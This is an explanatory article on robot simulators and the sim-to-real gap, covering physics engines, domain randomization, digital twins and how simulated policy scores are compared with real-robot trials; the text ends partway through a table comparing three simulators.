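# Simulation, digital twins and the sim-to-real gap in validating robot behavior

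## How robot simulators work and where they differ from the physical world

A robot simulator is a program that calculates how a robot and the objects around it would move, and what the robot's sensors would read. Engineers use simulators to design robots, train the software that controls them, and test that software before it runs on hardware. A simulator can run thousands of trials overnight without damaging any equipment. But every simulator is an approximation, so a robot that behaves well in simulation may behave differently in a real factory or kitchen.

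The software under test is increasingly a *learned policy*, a program that is trained rather than hand-written and turns a robot's sensor readings into motion commands. Some policies take in a short list of numbers, such as joint angles and the estimated position of an object. Others go straight from camera images to joint commands. Lee (2026) points out in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that this removes the need for a separate position estimator but makes the policy more work to validate, because it has to learn both what matters in the image and how to act on it. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Testers mostly judge such programs by running them. A *rollout* is one run, from a starting state to success, failure or a time limit.

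The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between how a policy behaves in simulation and on the physical robot. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, call this the performance gap and write it as |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, where J is the average score that policy π earns in each environment. They use "reality gap" for differences between the environments themselves, in how one state leads to the next and what the sensors report. The distinction is useful because the size of the reality gap doesn't determine the size of the performance gap. A policy can tolerate many simulator errors but fail because of one wrong value that its task depends on.

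### One time step

The *physics engine* is the part of a simulator that computes motion, contact and friction, in small time steps. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey by Abuelsamen (2026) of 113 methods for multi-fingered hands, describes a simulated hand whose physics advances 1/120 of a second at a time, while the policy issues a command every 1/60 of a second. For the legged robot in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms via Simulator-Side Dynamics Normalization* (2026), the physics step is 3 milliseconds and the policy issues a command every 18 milliseconds, so each command stays in force for six steps.

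A policy controls a simulated robot by sending commands, such as a target angle for each joint. Many simulators pause the physics until the policy responds, so each command takes effect without delay. A physical arm keeps moving while the camera captures an image, the network computes a command and the command is transmitted. Lee notes that a policy running at 10 to 50 updates per second leaves 20 to 100 milliseconds between commands, even when it misses no deadlines. A gripper moving at half a meter per second covers 3 cm in 60 milliseconds.

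Simulators can imitate the delay. *Isaac Lab* (2025), the paper on NVIDIA's simulation framework of that name, describes a motor model that holds each command in a buffer for a set number of steps. But someone has to measure the real delay first. For *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026), the researchers played the same joint trajectory on the real hand and in simulation, then found the time shifts that best aligned the two. This gave separate delays for the joint readings, the commands and the wrist camera. A fixed delay still leaves out irregular timing, lost messages and the fallback motions a real robot makes when its connection drops.

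Next, the actuator model turns the target angle into a torque. It usually uses a proportional-derivative (PD) controller, τ = k_p(q* − q) − k_d·q̇, which pulls the joint toward its target q* in proportion to the remaining error and subtracts damping in proportion to speed. In simulation, this torque appears at the joint instantly. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) explains that a real motor must also accelerate its own rotor and overcome friction, external load and cogging (the magnetic unevenness you can feel when turning a motor by hand). The available torque falls as the motor speeds up and as the battery voltage drops. Aljalbout and colleagues add that vendors' firmware often contains filters and limits that users cannot inspect.

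Motors may account for more of the sim-to-real gap than is usually recognized. In the literature on robot hands, Abuelsamen finds that where researchers have identified a cause, it is usually perception or actuation and seldom contact. *KlaskTron* (2026) describes a platform for robots that compete physically. Its builders recorded about 12.5 minutes of real motion, trained a small neural network to predict the next velocity from the last ten time steps, and replaced the simulator's ideal motor with that network. Policies trained this way worked on the hardware without further training, while policies trained with idealized physics failed, even with domain randomization (training across many simulators with randomly drawn parameters). The result comes from one machine, so it doesn't establish how common this is.

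For legged robots, *Towards bridging the gap* (2025) reports that policies trained without actuator models can fail even at low speeds. In its measurements, however, the electrical loop inside the motor drive followed torque commands up to about 346 Hz, so it can be treated as nearly perfect at the frequencies where a policy operates. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) instead describes motor electrics as a filter that delays torque and limits its peaks. Both can be right about different motors, so it is worth measuring the robot's own motor before relying on either description.

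With the torques known, the engine solves an equation of motion:

M·a + b = τ + Jᵀf

Here M is the inertia of the robot and the box, a is their accelerations, b is gravity and the forces that arise from motion itself, τ is the motor torques, and f is the contact forces, which Jᵀ converts into their effect on each joint. The equation treats every link as rigid, but real links bend and vibrate under load, and real gears have some play. All the terms except f are routine to compute.

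To find f, the engine must first work out where the bodies touch, and for speed it uses simpler shapes than the ones on the screen. Abuelsamen gives the example of a convex hull, the smallest shape without hollows that encloses an object. Around a cup, the hull fills the hollow with invisible material, so a fingertip reaching inside stops in mid-air at the rim. Better contact mathematics cannot fix this. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark of eight methods for locating contact points, none of which gave correct information in every test case.

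Real contact forces come from repulsion between atoms and from microscopic bumps that deform and interlock, and nobody can compute that at the scale of a robot. Engines therefore reproduce what contacts do without reproducing how they do it, as Beker and colleagues put it. Two surfaces push each other apart only when they touch. Friction is at most μ times the normal force, where μ is the friction coefficient for the two surfaces. A box sticks while the force needed to hold it still is below this limit. Once it slides, friction equals the limit and opposes the motion.

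Applying these rules exactly to many contacts at once is hard, so many engines relax them for speed. The tutorial distinguishes exact rewrites of the rules, which keep the same solutions, from relaxations, which change the physics. *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023) compared the common variants and concluded that some can severely widen the reality gap. A *contact artifact* is motion that the engine's treatment of contact produces but real physics would not. However, *Computation*, a chapter in the documentation of the widely used engine MuJoCo, presents strict models, like relaxed ones, as approximations to reality. All materials give a little, so a contact that also gives a little may be more realistic. In such an engine, somebody chooses the stiffness that determines how far the box sinks into the table.

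The engine then updates the state. Most engines add acceleration times step length to the old velocity, then add the new velocity times step length to the old position.

Last, the simulator generates the sensor readings. Good renderers trace rays of light through the scene. Simpler ones use an ideal pinhole camera and leave out lens flare, color fringing and the skew that a rolling shutter gives to moving objects. Generic materials and backgrounds produce the wrong reflections and shadows. Simulated sensor noise is often a random number with a fixed spread. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, a real depth camera's measurements become less certain with distance, have gaps at the edges of objects and contain errors that vary by surface. The policy receives the image and issues its next command, and the cycle repeats, so an error at any stage alters the next image and therefore the next command.

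A test report needs to name the solver and the settings as well as the simulator, because the simulator's name alone doesn't identify which of these approximations were used. Newton, an open-source engine developed jointly by Disney Research, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA (Linux Foundation, 2025), offers several contact solvers. An experiment in Isaac Lab may run on NVIDIA's PhysX engine or on MuJoCo's soft contacts, and Abuelsamen warns that the two produce different errors.

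### A sliding box, and two ways to be wrong

Suppose the arm lets go of the box at speed v. The friction force is μmg, where m is the mass of the box and g is gravitational acceleration, 9.81 m/s². The box therefore decelerates at μg and stops after a distance of v²/(2μg). At 1 m/s it travels about 10 cm if μ is 0.5 and 17 cm if μ is 0.3. Both values of μ are plausible for ordinary materials, and μ can vary on a single table with wear, moisture or texture. The difference in distance grows with the square of the speed, so at 2 m/s the box travels 41 or 68 cm.

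The step-by-step update also introduces an error. With steps of 1/120 of a second, the box stops at 9.8 cm instead of 10.2 under the rule above, because each step uses the already reduced velocity. Shorter steps shrink that 4 mm error toward zero, but they don't reduce the 7 cm error caused by a wrong μ.

Engineers distinguish *verification*, checking whether the program solves its equations correctly, from *validation*, checking whether those equations and their parameters describe the world well enough for the purpose. According to the MuJoCo documentation, ten sweeps of one of its solvers give results practically indistinguishable from the exact optimum for typical robot models. This is good evidence for verification, but it doesn't show whether the simulated friction matches that of a real surface.

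The definition includes "for the purpose" because a simulation can be adequate for one use and inadequate for another. If the true value of μ is 0.3, a simulation that sets it to 0.5 is still adequate for checking that a box released at 1 m/s stays on a table with a meter to spare, but not for landing the box within 5 cm of a mark. For this reason, standards bodies speak of a simulation's *credibility* for a stated use rather than its general accuracy.

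### Learned simulators and digital twins

A *learned simulator*, or world model, is a neural network that replaces a physics engine and is trained to predict the robot's next state or camera image. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) describes how a policy runs inside one. The policy receives a real starting image and chooses actions, the network generates the images that should follow, and the policy then acts on those images, repeating until the rollout ends. This saves a lot of work because no one has to build the scene by hand. However, *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) warns that the generated motion can look plausible but be physically impossible.

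The two kinds of simulator also differ in how easily people can fix them. *Physical AI* (2026) observes that an engine's error can usually be traced to a parameter, a missing mechanism or a solver setting, while a learned model's error is spread across its weights. If the engine stops the box at 10 cm and the real one slides 17 cm, an engineer can measure μ and correct it. A video model may have no μ to correct, and the obvious remedy is to train it on more recordings of sliding boxes. Hybrids are common. NVIDIA's Cosmos-Transfer leaves the physics to an engine and generates only the realistic pictures, and the KlaskTron builders used a learned model only for the motor.

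*Digital twin* is a looser term than either. Strictly, a digital twin is a model of one particular physical system, kept up to date with data from that system. Its calculations can come from a physics engine or a learned simulator. John Vickers of NASA coined the name in 2010. Some engineers also require that data flow both ways, and call a model that only receives data a digital shadow. In commercial use the term often covers any detailed model of a machine or factory, even one that has never received a measurement. A true twin of the pushing table would re-estimate μ from real pushes and so detect changes in the surface, while a static copy would keep using 0.5. So when a vendor reports tests "on a digital twin", readers need to know what data the model receives and when it last received any.

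### Four claims a simulated test may have to support

People use simulated tests to support four different claims: that one policy is better than another, that a policy succeeds at a certain rate, that it fails in certain situations, and that serious harm is rarer than some limit. The sliding box shows how a simulator can be right about one of these claims and wrong about another. Suppose the task is to stop the box 10 cm from the release point, give or take 5 cm, on a table whose edge is 25 cm away. Policy A always releases the box at 1 m/s, while Policy B releases it at speeds spread evenly between 0.7 and 1.3 m/s. The friction coefficient μ is 0.5 in the simulator and 0.3 on the real table.

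| | Simulation (μ = 0.5) | Real table (μ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A succeeds | 100% | 0% |
| Policy B succeeds | 85% | 40% |
| Policy B sends the box off the edge | never | about 1 push in 7 |

One wrong coefficient reverses the ranking of the two policies and makes both success rates wrong. The simulation still correctly predicts how policy B fails. It shows B overshooting on its fastest pushes, and B also overshoots on the real table, but starting at a lower speed.

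Published evidence for using simulators to compare policies can look very strong. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) reports that scores from its learned simulator have a Pearson correlation of 0.989 with real evaluations, and a rank correlation, which considers only the order, of 0.970. Neither figure would change if the simulator added twenty percentage points to every policy's success rate. High correlation therefore supports a claim about which policy is better, but doesn't establish how often either policy succeeds on a real robot.

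A claim about success rates also needs an agreed definition of success and a stated number of trials. Abuelsamen examined 113 papers on robot hands. Of these, 98 give a success criterion, but no two criteria are the same, and only 70 give the number of trials on which a reported rate is based. Even a correct rate doesn't show how a policy fails. Two policies that each succeed nine times in ten are not equivalent if one fails by stopping short and the other by hitting someone.

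A newer use of learned simulators is to look for failures. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, describes a shift from using them only as cheap training environments toward using them to compare policies and detect likely failures. The method in *StressDream* (2026) steers a video model to find which expert demonstrations are prone to failure, then gives those more weight in further training. A tester can check whether a failure found this way is real by trying to reproduce it on the robot, but this approach misses failures that the simulator cannot produce.

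The main difficulty with using simulators to support claims about rare harm is that more rollouts reduce only the error due to chance. Simulators are attractive for these claims because they can run enough trials to test whether an event happens less than once in a million, and physical robots cannot. With μ at 0.5, policy B's fastest push stops at 17 cm, so a million more simulated pushes would still put no box on the floor.

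## Training experiments that vary the simulator

Engineers who don't know whether a table's friction coefficient is 0.3 or 0.5 can train the policy on both. In *domain randomization*, the training program draws uncertain parameters like this one at random at the start of each simulated trial, so the policy has to handle many slightly different conditions. Experiments with this method matter for testing as well as training, because they compare scores in simulation with results on hardware.

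### Averaging over simulators

Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in the review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, write ξ for the list of simulator parameters, such as masses, friction coefficients, delays and colors. Engineers choose a distribution p(ξ) over them. If J(π, ξ) is the average score of policy π in the simulator with parameters ξ, ordinary training maximizes J for one fixed ξ, and domain randomization maximizes the average:

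max over π of E_{ξ∼p(ξ)} [ J(π, ξ) ]

The sliding box in the earlier example has to stop 10 cm away, give or take 5 cm. Suppose the training program draws μ evenly between 0.3 and 0.6. A release at 1 m/s succeeds whenever μ is above 0.34, which is 87% of draws. A release at 0.85 m/s stops the box between 6 and 12 cm away for every μ in the range, so it succeeds on every draw and training tends to select it. But at μ = 0.5 the slower release stops the box at 7.4 cm, while the faster one stops it within 2 mm of the target. Roboticists call such a policy conservative because it gives up some performance in the most likely conditions to stay acceptable in the others. If the highest μ is more than three times the lowest, no single release speed succeeds across the whole range.

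Because the objective is an average, a policy can also score well while failing badly in a few of the simulators. He and Xu (2026), in the survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, describe variants that instead optimize the policy's performance in the simulators where it scores worst. They consider this worthwhile when the target is unknown and failure would have serious consequences, and wasteful otherwise.

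Visual randomization changes what the camera sees. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks to locate an object on a table from a single image. For each training image, their program did the following:

- placed the object at random, with up to ten distracting objects around it
- gave every surface a random color, gradient or checker pattern
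- varied the number, position and shine of the lights
- moved the camera within a box of 10 × 5 × 10 cm and changed its angle and field of view
- added random noise to the image

The simulated training images looked nothing like a real room. The hope was that, with enough variety, a real photograph would be just one more variation. On 480 real photographs, the networks located objects to within about 1.5 cm on average, which was accurate enough for a robot to grasp them in clutter. The error on simulated images was 0.3 to 0.5 cm, so testing only in simulation would have understated the real error by a factor of three or more.

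Dynamics randomization changes how things move in the simulator. Engineers list the parameters that matter for the task, measure or estimate each one, and choose a range around that value. The program draws one value per parameter at the start of a rollout and usually holds it until the end. Muratore and colleagues explain that redrawing values at every time step causes problems. If the blocks in a stack change size mid-trial, for example, they lose contact or overlap, and the engine produces motion unrelated to the task. Engineers have to add by hand any effects that the engine lacks, such as slack in the gears. Many also apply small random pushes to stand in for whatever they have left out.

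### From a walking robot to a Rubik's Cube

The idea of varying the simulator during training predates deep learning. Muratore and colleagues trace its roots to the Monte Carlo method, published in 1949, which computes results from repeated random sampling. In 1995, Jakobi and colleagues added random noise to sensors and motors during learning, and Muratore and colleagues credit them with arguably the first transfer from simulation to a real robot.

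In an early study, *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained three groups of 100 controllers for the Minitaur, a small four-legged robot. The first group trained in a standard simulator, the second in the same simulator with random shoves, and the third with the shoves plus a better motor model and realistic delays. The researchers then took the three controllers from each group that scored best in simulation and ran each one three times on the robot. All of them had done well in simulation, but only those from the third group did about as well on the robot. Removing either the better motor model or the delays made the controllers fail again.

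He and Xu cite this as evidence that dynamics randomization alone was insufficient. The comparison used shoves rather than randomized parameters, although Tan and colleagues found that the two had similar effects. Tan and colleagues also found that controllers trained with randomization scored lower on average across simulated test conditions, but their scores varied less.

Later work on four-legged robots reached similar conclusions. *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* (2020) found that common dynamics randomization often added negligible robustness, and recommends randomizing only the parameters to which the policy is sensitive. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) describes training a policy for a Unitree Go1 in 4,096 parallel simulations with randomized friction and mass. The researchers still had significant trouble transferring the policy to the real robot until they added a neural network that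 imitates the real motors.

Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI took randomization much further in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018). They trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to one target orientation after another. They varied masses by up to 50% and friction by up to 30%, and added motor delays, gear slack and lost tracking markers. The score was the number of targets reached in a row, up to 50. The median was 50 in simulation and 13 on the real hand.

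Choosing those ranges took months of manual tuning. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) replaced this tuning with *automatic domain randomization*. Every parameter starts at a single value, calibrated on the real hand where possible, and has its own lower and upper limit. The program repeatedly picks one parameter, sets it to one of its limits, draws the others at random, and runs the policy. Once it has enough results for that limit, it averages them and moves the limit outward by a fixed step if the average is above a high threshold, or inward if it is below a low one. The simulator therefore gets harder only as fast as the policy improves. By the end of training, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s².

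The researchers compared policies on the block task, mostly with 500 simulated and 10 real trials each. These are the average scores:

| Policy | Simulation | Real hand |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, as first reported | 43.4 | 18.8 |
| Same 2018 policy, retested in 2019 | 33.8 | 4.0 |
| Hand-chosen ranges, 14 days of training | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, 14 days of training | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

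The two 14-day policies differ only in their randomization. The policy trained with hand-chosen ranges did slightly better in simulation, but the one trained with automatic ranges did five times as well on the robot. The simulated test drew its parameters from the hand-chosen ranges, so it tested the first policy under its training conditions and could not reveal that those ranges no longer fitted the hardware. This can happen quickly. The 2018 policy did worse when it was retested, and Akkaya and colleagues presume this was because both the hand and the simulator had changed in the meantime.

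For the Rubik's Cube, ordinary solver software worked out the moves and the policy carried them out. With sensors inside the cube reporting the angles of its faces, the best policy completed half of a difficult scramble in six of ten trials and all of it in two. With cameras alone, it completed half in two trials and never finished. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%, so the experiment showed that transfer was possible after roughly 13,000 years of simulated practice but didn't establish that it was reliable.

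The same project also tested visual randomization, which made a camera network less accurate in simulation but far more accurate in reality. A network trained without randomization misjudged the cube's orientation by 4° in simulation and 129° in reality, compared with 6.5° and 7.8° for one trained with it.

### When a policy trained on many simulators should work

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, asked when all this is guaranteed to work. They treat the simulator as a set of possible environments and assume that the real one, M*, is among them, although nobody knows which it is. They then bound the shortfall of the trained policy π against the best possible policy for the real environment:

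Gap(π) = V*(M*) − V^π(M*)

V is the total reward over a trial of H steps. Chen and colleagues call this shortfall the sim-to-real gap, although the term usually refers to the difference in one policy's performance between simulation and the real world, and theirs compares two policies in the same world. At worst, the shortfall could be proportional to H. They prove that it grows only about as fast as √H if the set of environments is finite or varies smoothly, and that the bound is log³H if the set is finite and its members are clearly distinguishable. In either case, the loss per step shrinks toward zero as trials get longer.

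The proof depends on the policy having memory. In a known environment, the best action depends only on the current state. Under randomization, the policy isn't told which environment it is in and has to infer this from what has happened so far. A box-pushing policy with memory could give the box a gentle test push, measure how far it slides, infer μ, and use that to choose the speed of the next push. This works even when μ varies too widely for any single speed to work.

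Akkaya and colleagues found signs of this in their hand policy, which had a memory. They trained a small network to predict from that memory whether the simulated cube was larger or smaller than average. Its accuracy was near chance at the start of a trial and rose above 80% within ten seconds. When the researchers wiped the memory mid-trial, the policy slowed down and then recovered. These tests show that the policy could identify simulated worlds, but because they were run in simulation, it is less certain how the policy used its memory on the real hand.

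The guarantee holds only if training finds the best policy for the whole set, which no practical algorithm is certain to do, and if the robot can get from any state to any other in a bounded expected time. Without the second condition, the shortfall can grow in proportion to H. A box on the floor or a broken gripper violates that condition, so the theorem does not cover irreversible accidents. The bound also worsens with the cube of the number of candidate environments when they are distinguishable, so engineers cannot simply add more to be safe.

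An alternative is to let real data choose the distribution. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, start from recordings of the real system, each consisting of a state s, an action a and the next state s′. They choose the distribution p that makes the recordings most probable:

max over p of Σ log E_{ξ∼p} [ P_ξ(s′ | s, a) ]

P_ξ is the probability of the recorded outcome under the simulator with parameters ξ. As recordings accumulate, the fitted distribution provably converges on the true parameters and its spread shrinks to zero. With unlimited data, the result is a calibrated simulator without randomization, much like the one engineers seek when they fit a digital twin to an installed robot.

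But this theorem also assumes that some setting of the simulator matches reality, and it requires the recordings to identify that setting. If the table may be slightly tilted, uphill pushes alone cannot distinguish a steeper slope from a higher μ, because both stop the box sooner. Adding downhill pushes separates the two, because a steeper slope then makes the box slide farther while a higher μ still stops it sooner.

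### A humanoid outside its training range

What happens when reality is not in the set? Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, tested this on TOCABI, a humanoid 180 cm tall that weighs about 100 kg. They begin by rewriting what randomization does. In the equation of motion M·a + b = τ + Jᵀf, changing the parameters changes M, b and f by some amounts ΔM, Δb and Δf. Moving the changes to the right-hand side gives

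M·a + b = τ + Jᵀf + [ −ΔM·a − Δb + JᵀΔf ]

So randomizing parameters is equivalent to adding an extra torque, the term in brackets, to an unchanged robot. (The full equation has another term for motor errors.) The simulator's formulas determine the form of that torque. If they have no term for springy joints, no choice of masses and friction coefficients will reliably reproduce their effect.

Cha and colleagues therefore generated the extra torque with a small neural network that takes the robot's state as input. They gave this network new random weights at the start of each rollout and never trained it, so each rollout distorted the physics in a different, arbitrary way, with torques of up to 50 newton-meters per joint. For comparison, they trained some policies with standard domain randomization and others with random forces that don't depend on the robot's state.

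On the laboratory floor, all three kinds of policy walked about equally well. The researchers then fitted different feet that added 3 kg each, mounted extra batteries, and sent the robot across a soft gym mat 6 cm thick. The policies from all three training runs with standard randomization fell. Those trained with random forces had mixed results, and all three trained with the network torques succeeded. Three training runs per method is a small sample, but the difference is stark, and it did not appear in the ordinary laboratory test.

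A simulated test ranked the policies in the same order as the test on the mat. In a second simulator, the researchers added soft ground, rough terrain and altered feet, all of which were absent from training. All the standard policies fell within six seconds, two of the random-force policies fell later, and all the network-torque policies kept walking for the full minute. Testers can apparently use a simulator to identify policies that are likely to fail in unfamiliar conditions, if they include effects that they withheld from training.

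Two further simulated tests compared parameter values outside the training range with an effect missing from training. Stretching the randomization ranges 10% beyond their training limits lowered the standard policies' success rate only from 94.1% to 89.5%. Adding springs to the joints, which no training parameter represented, reduced their average forward speed to zero. Training on a wider range of distortions kept the network-torque policies moving in the spring test, but only at 0.36 m/s when the command was 0.8 m/s.

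Widening the parameter ranges as a remedy could also have made the robot less accurate. Among three widths tested for standard randomization, the middle one gave the lowest typical error in following the commanded forward speed, at 0.20 m/s, compared with 0.27 m/s for the wide ranges and 0.35 m/s for the narrow ones.

### An argument against too much fidelity

*Too Much of a Good Thing* (Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues, 2026) argues that making the simulator more accurate, to capture anything randomization leaves out, can get in the way of learning. It is a position paper based on work with Apptronik's Apollo humanoid.

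They argue partly on organizational grounds that matching a simulator to a robot takes so much work, and carries over so poorly to other simulators, that teams become locked into one simulator. Their other argument is mechanical. Policies learn by trying random joint targets. A heavy robot needs stiff joint control to hold itself up, and the required stiffness grows with mass times height. If every dimension doubles, the required stiffness rises 16-fold but the available motor torque rises only 8-fold, so the same random change of target uses twice the share of available torque. In an accurate simulator, a large humanoid's motors therefore spend much of early training at their limits, and the policy learns little.

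One remedy uses two simulators. Researchers first train a policy in an idealized simulator with softer control and no joint friction, delay or torque limits, along with a model that predicts the robot's next pose. They then train a second policy to reproduce the predicted poses in an accurate simulator that they have checked against the hardware. This second policy runs on the Apollo robot.

The scaling argument is persuasive for robots with similar proportions and fixed gear ratios. The evidence for the remedy is weaker, because the paper gives no success rates on hardware and no comparison with training in the accurate simulator from the start. Its statement that teams have moved away from heavy randomization is also hard to reconcile with the Go1 and TOCABI work of the same year. Still, the paper separates training from testing, which are easy to confuse, and a simulator that is good for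 training can be bad for testing. Any claim about Apollo's real behavior depends on the second simulator and isn't weakened by the simplifications in the first.

### What success under randomization shows

A high success rate across randomized simulators shows that a policy tolerates the variations its engineers chose, but the rate depends on the distribution p(ξ) they sample from as well as on the policy. With the same arm and table, the 1 m/s push succeeds in 87% of trials when μ ranges from 0.3 to 0.6 and in 100% when it ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. Treating either figure as a real-world success rate would require evidence that p(ξ) matches how often those conditions occur where the robot works.

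The figure also doesn't account for effects that no parameter represents. Suppose friction on the real table falls as the box speeds up. A policy with memory makes its gentle test push, estimates a μ that is too high for fast motion, and overshoots. Drawing μ from a wider range doesn't test this case, because μ is the same at all speeds in every simulated world.

Cloth poses this difficulty in practice because its stretch and stiffness are hard to see and measure. He and Xu describe a 2018 experiment in which a policy trained with visual and dynamics randomization succeeded at the easiest real cloth task about 90% of the time, but at diagonal folding only 40% of the time and at hanging 47%. They compare four such projects and find that randomizing more heavily helped least. Changing what the robot takes from simulation, such as using a single flinging motion instead of a whole policy, helped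 more, although the projects differ too much to rank.

Policies sometimes cope with conditions that were absent from their training. Akkaya and colleagues put a rubber glove on their physical robot hand, tied some of its fingers together and poked the cube with a plush giraffe. The policy still managed several moves in each case, but they did not measure how often it worked.

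## Trials of the same policies in simulation and on real robots

Engineers can check directly whether a simulator predicts real behavior by building a simulated copy of each real task, running several policies in both, and comparing the scores. A *paired trial* is a real trial of a policy together with a simulated trial of the same policy in a reconstruction of the same situation. Many studies pair only the real and simulated scenes. They draw starting positions from the same ranges in both but don't reproduce each real starting position in simulation.

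### Two measures of agreement

Suppose there are N policies, and policy i scores R_i on the robot and S_i in simulation. A score can be a success rate or an average of partial credit for reaching, lifting and placing an object. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the points (R_i, S_i) follow a straight line:

r = Σ(R_i − R̄)(S_i − S̄) / √[ Σ(R_i − R̄)² · Σ(S_i − S̄)² ]

R̄ and S̄ are the averages over all policies. A value of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, which need not be the line of equal scores.

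Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, wanted a measure closer to the decision a developer makes, which is to pick the better policy. Ordinary rank correlation treats every swap of neighbors alike, whether the two policies are nearly equal or far apart. But real trials are noisy, so nearly equal policies often swap places by chance. Their *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) weights each mistake by the real difference in performance:

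MMRV = (1/N) Σ_i max_j |R_i − R_j| · 1[ (S_i < S_j) ≠ (R_i < R_j) ]

The last factor is 1 if simulation and reality order policies i and j differently, and 0 if they agree. For each policy, you find the largest gap in real performance between it and any policy that the simulation ranks in the wrong order relative to it. The score is the average of these gaps, and lower is better.

| Policy | Real score | Simulated score |
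|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Here r is about 0.89. The simulation puts only A and B in the wrong order, and their real scores differ by 0.2, so MMRV is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.1. Despite these good figures, a team that relied on the simulation would deploy B, which scores 20 percentage points lower than A on the real robot. Adding four bad policies that the simulation ranks correctly would halve MMRV to 0.05, but the team would still choose B.

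The meaning of a correlation between simulated and real scores also depends on what each point represents. *H2RBench* (2026), for example, computes its correlation over 16 combinations of a method and a task. Suppose two policies score 0.9 and 0.8 on an easy real task and 0.2 and 0.1 on a hard one, while in simulation they score 0.8 and 0.9, then 0.1 and 0.2. The four pooled points have a correlation of 0.96 because the simulation correctly shows which task is easier, even though it ranks the policies in the wrong order on both tasks.

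### From pasted backgrounds to scanned rooms

Li and colleagues also built SIMPLER, the first simulation of this kind for policies that handle objects. It places a photograph of the real scene behind the simulated robot and objects. This works only if the camera stays still, but most general-purpose policies now also use a camera on the robot's wrist, which moves. *AutoEval* (2025), which describes a system for running automated trials on real robots, reports that those trials tracked the results of human-run trials more closely than SIMPLER's scores did.

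Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PolaRiS*, instead reconstruct the whole scene in three dimensions:

1. A person films the room for two to five minutes with a printed calibration board in view, and films the robot separately.
2. A program turns each video into a *Gaussian splat*, a cloud of small colored disks. It adjusts their positions, angles, colors and opacity until rendered images match the video.
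3. The program extracts a solid surface from the splat. The physics engine uses this surface for contact, while the disks supply the picture.
4. The disks that depict the robot are tied to its links, so the picture moves with the joints.
5. A generative model turns photographs of each object into a textured 3D shape. Contact settings are the engine's defaults, and masses usually follow from a default density.
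6. The user arranges the scene and writes down what counts as success.

This takes less than 20 minutes of a person's time and usually under an hour in total. But the result wasn't good enough on its own, because policies trained on real images behaved differently in the scanned scenes. Tests with real hardware in the loop suggested that the images caused more of this difference than the physics did. Jain and colleagues had people perform about 350 demonstrations in 15 other simulated scenes. They then trained each policy for another 1,000 steps on a mixture of 10% simulated and 90% original data, a step they call *co-training*.

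They then ran five policies in six real scenes, 20 times each, for 600 real trials. In simulation, they ran each policy 50 times per scene, out of over 93,000 rollouts across all their experiments. The simulated and real scores had an average correlation of 0.83. LIBERO, a popular hand-built benchmark, matched the real results much less closely. Nearly all the policies scored 90 to 95% on it, but their performance on the robot ranged from poor to good.

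The ranking was also robust to moderate errors in the physics. When the researchers varied friction and mass by up to 20% and controller settings by up to 10%, every policy scored lower, but the correlation stayed at 0.76 or above. These errors are smaller than the one in the sliding-box example, where the simulated friction coefficient was two-thirds too high.

One reason for caution about the 0.83 is that co-training changes the policy, so the simulated scores come from the retrained copies and the real scores from the originals. Jain and colleagues accept this because they treat every policy the same way. That is reasonable for comparing research models, but less so for someone who wants evidence about the exact program that will run near people.

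Five is also a small number of policies. Jain and colleagues calculate confidence intervals by resampling trials, so the intervals describe uncertainty about these five policies, but a buyer wants to know whether the simulator would rank other policies equally well. The usual approximation for that uncertainty transforms r to z = artanh(r), which has a standard error of 1/√(N − 3). For r = 0.83 and N = 5, z is 1.19, with a 95% interval from −0.20 to 2.57. This corresponds to a correlation between about −0.2 and 0.99. With 13 policies, the same correlation would have a lower limit of about 0.5.

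Even that calculation is too favorable, because it treats the five policies as independent draws from a wider population, and one of them is an early version of another. The correlation was at least 0.81 in each of the six scenes, so the result doesn't depend on any single scene, but the sample is still only five policies.

The quality of the scan also affects the correlation. *ReVeal* (2026) compares three reconstruction methods on the same evaluation scenes and reports correlations of 0.77, 0.85 and 0.96. A correlation is therefore specific to a particular set of reconstructed scenes as well as to the software that runs them.

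### Three simulators against one set of real trials

Most of these studies come from people validating their own simulator. Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, compared three that already existed. They took five VLAs from two families, Physical Intelligence's π models and NVIDIA's GR00T models, and matched nine tabletop tasks across the simulators and a real arm. They then changed the tasks in four ways and ran 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real trials. These are the correlations between simulated and real scores:

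| Change to the task | SIMPLER | VLA-Arena | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting, blur and contrast | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Positions of objects | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Wording of the instruction | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Unfamiliar objects | not tested | 0.81 | 0.88 |
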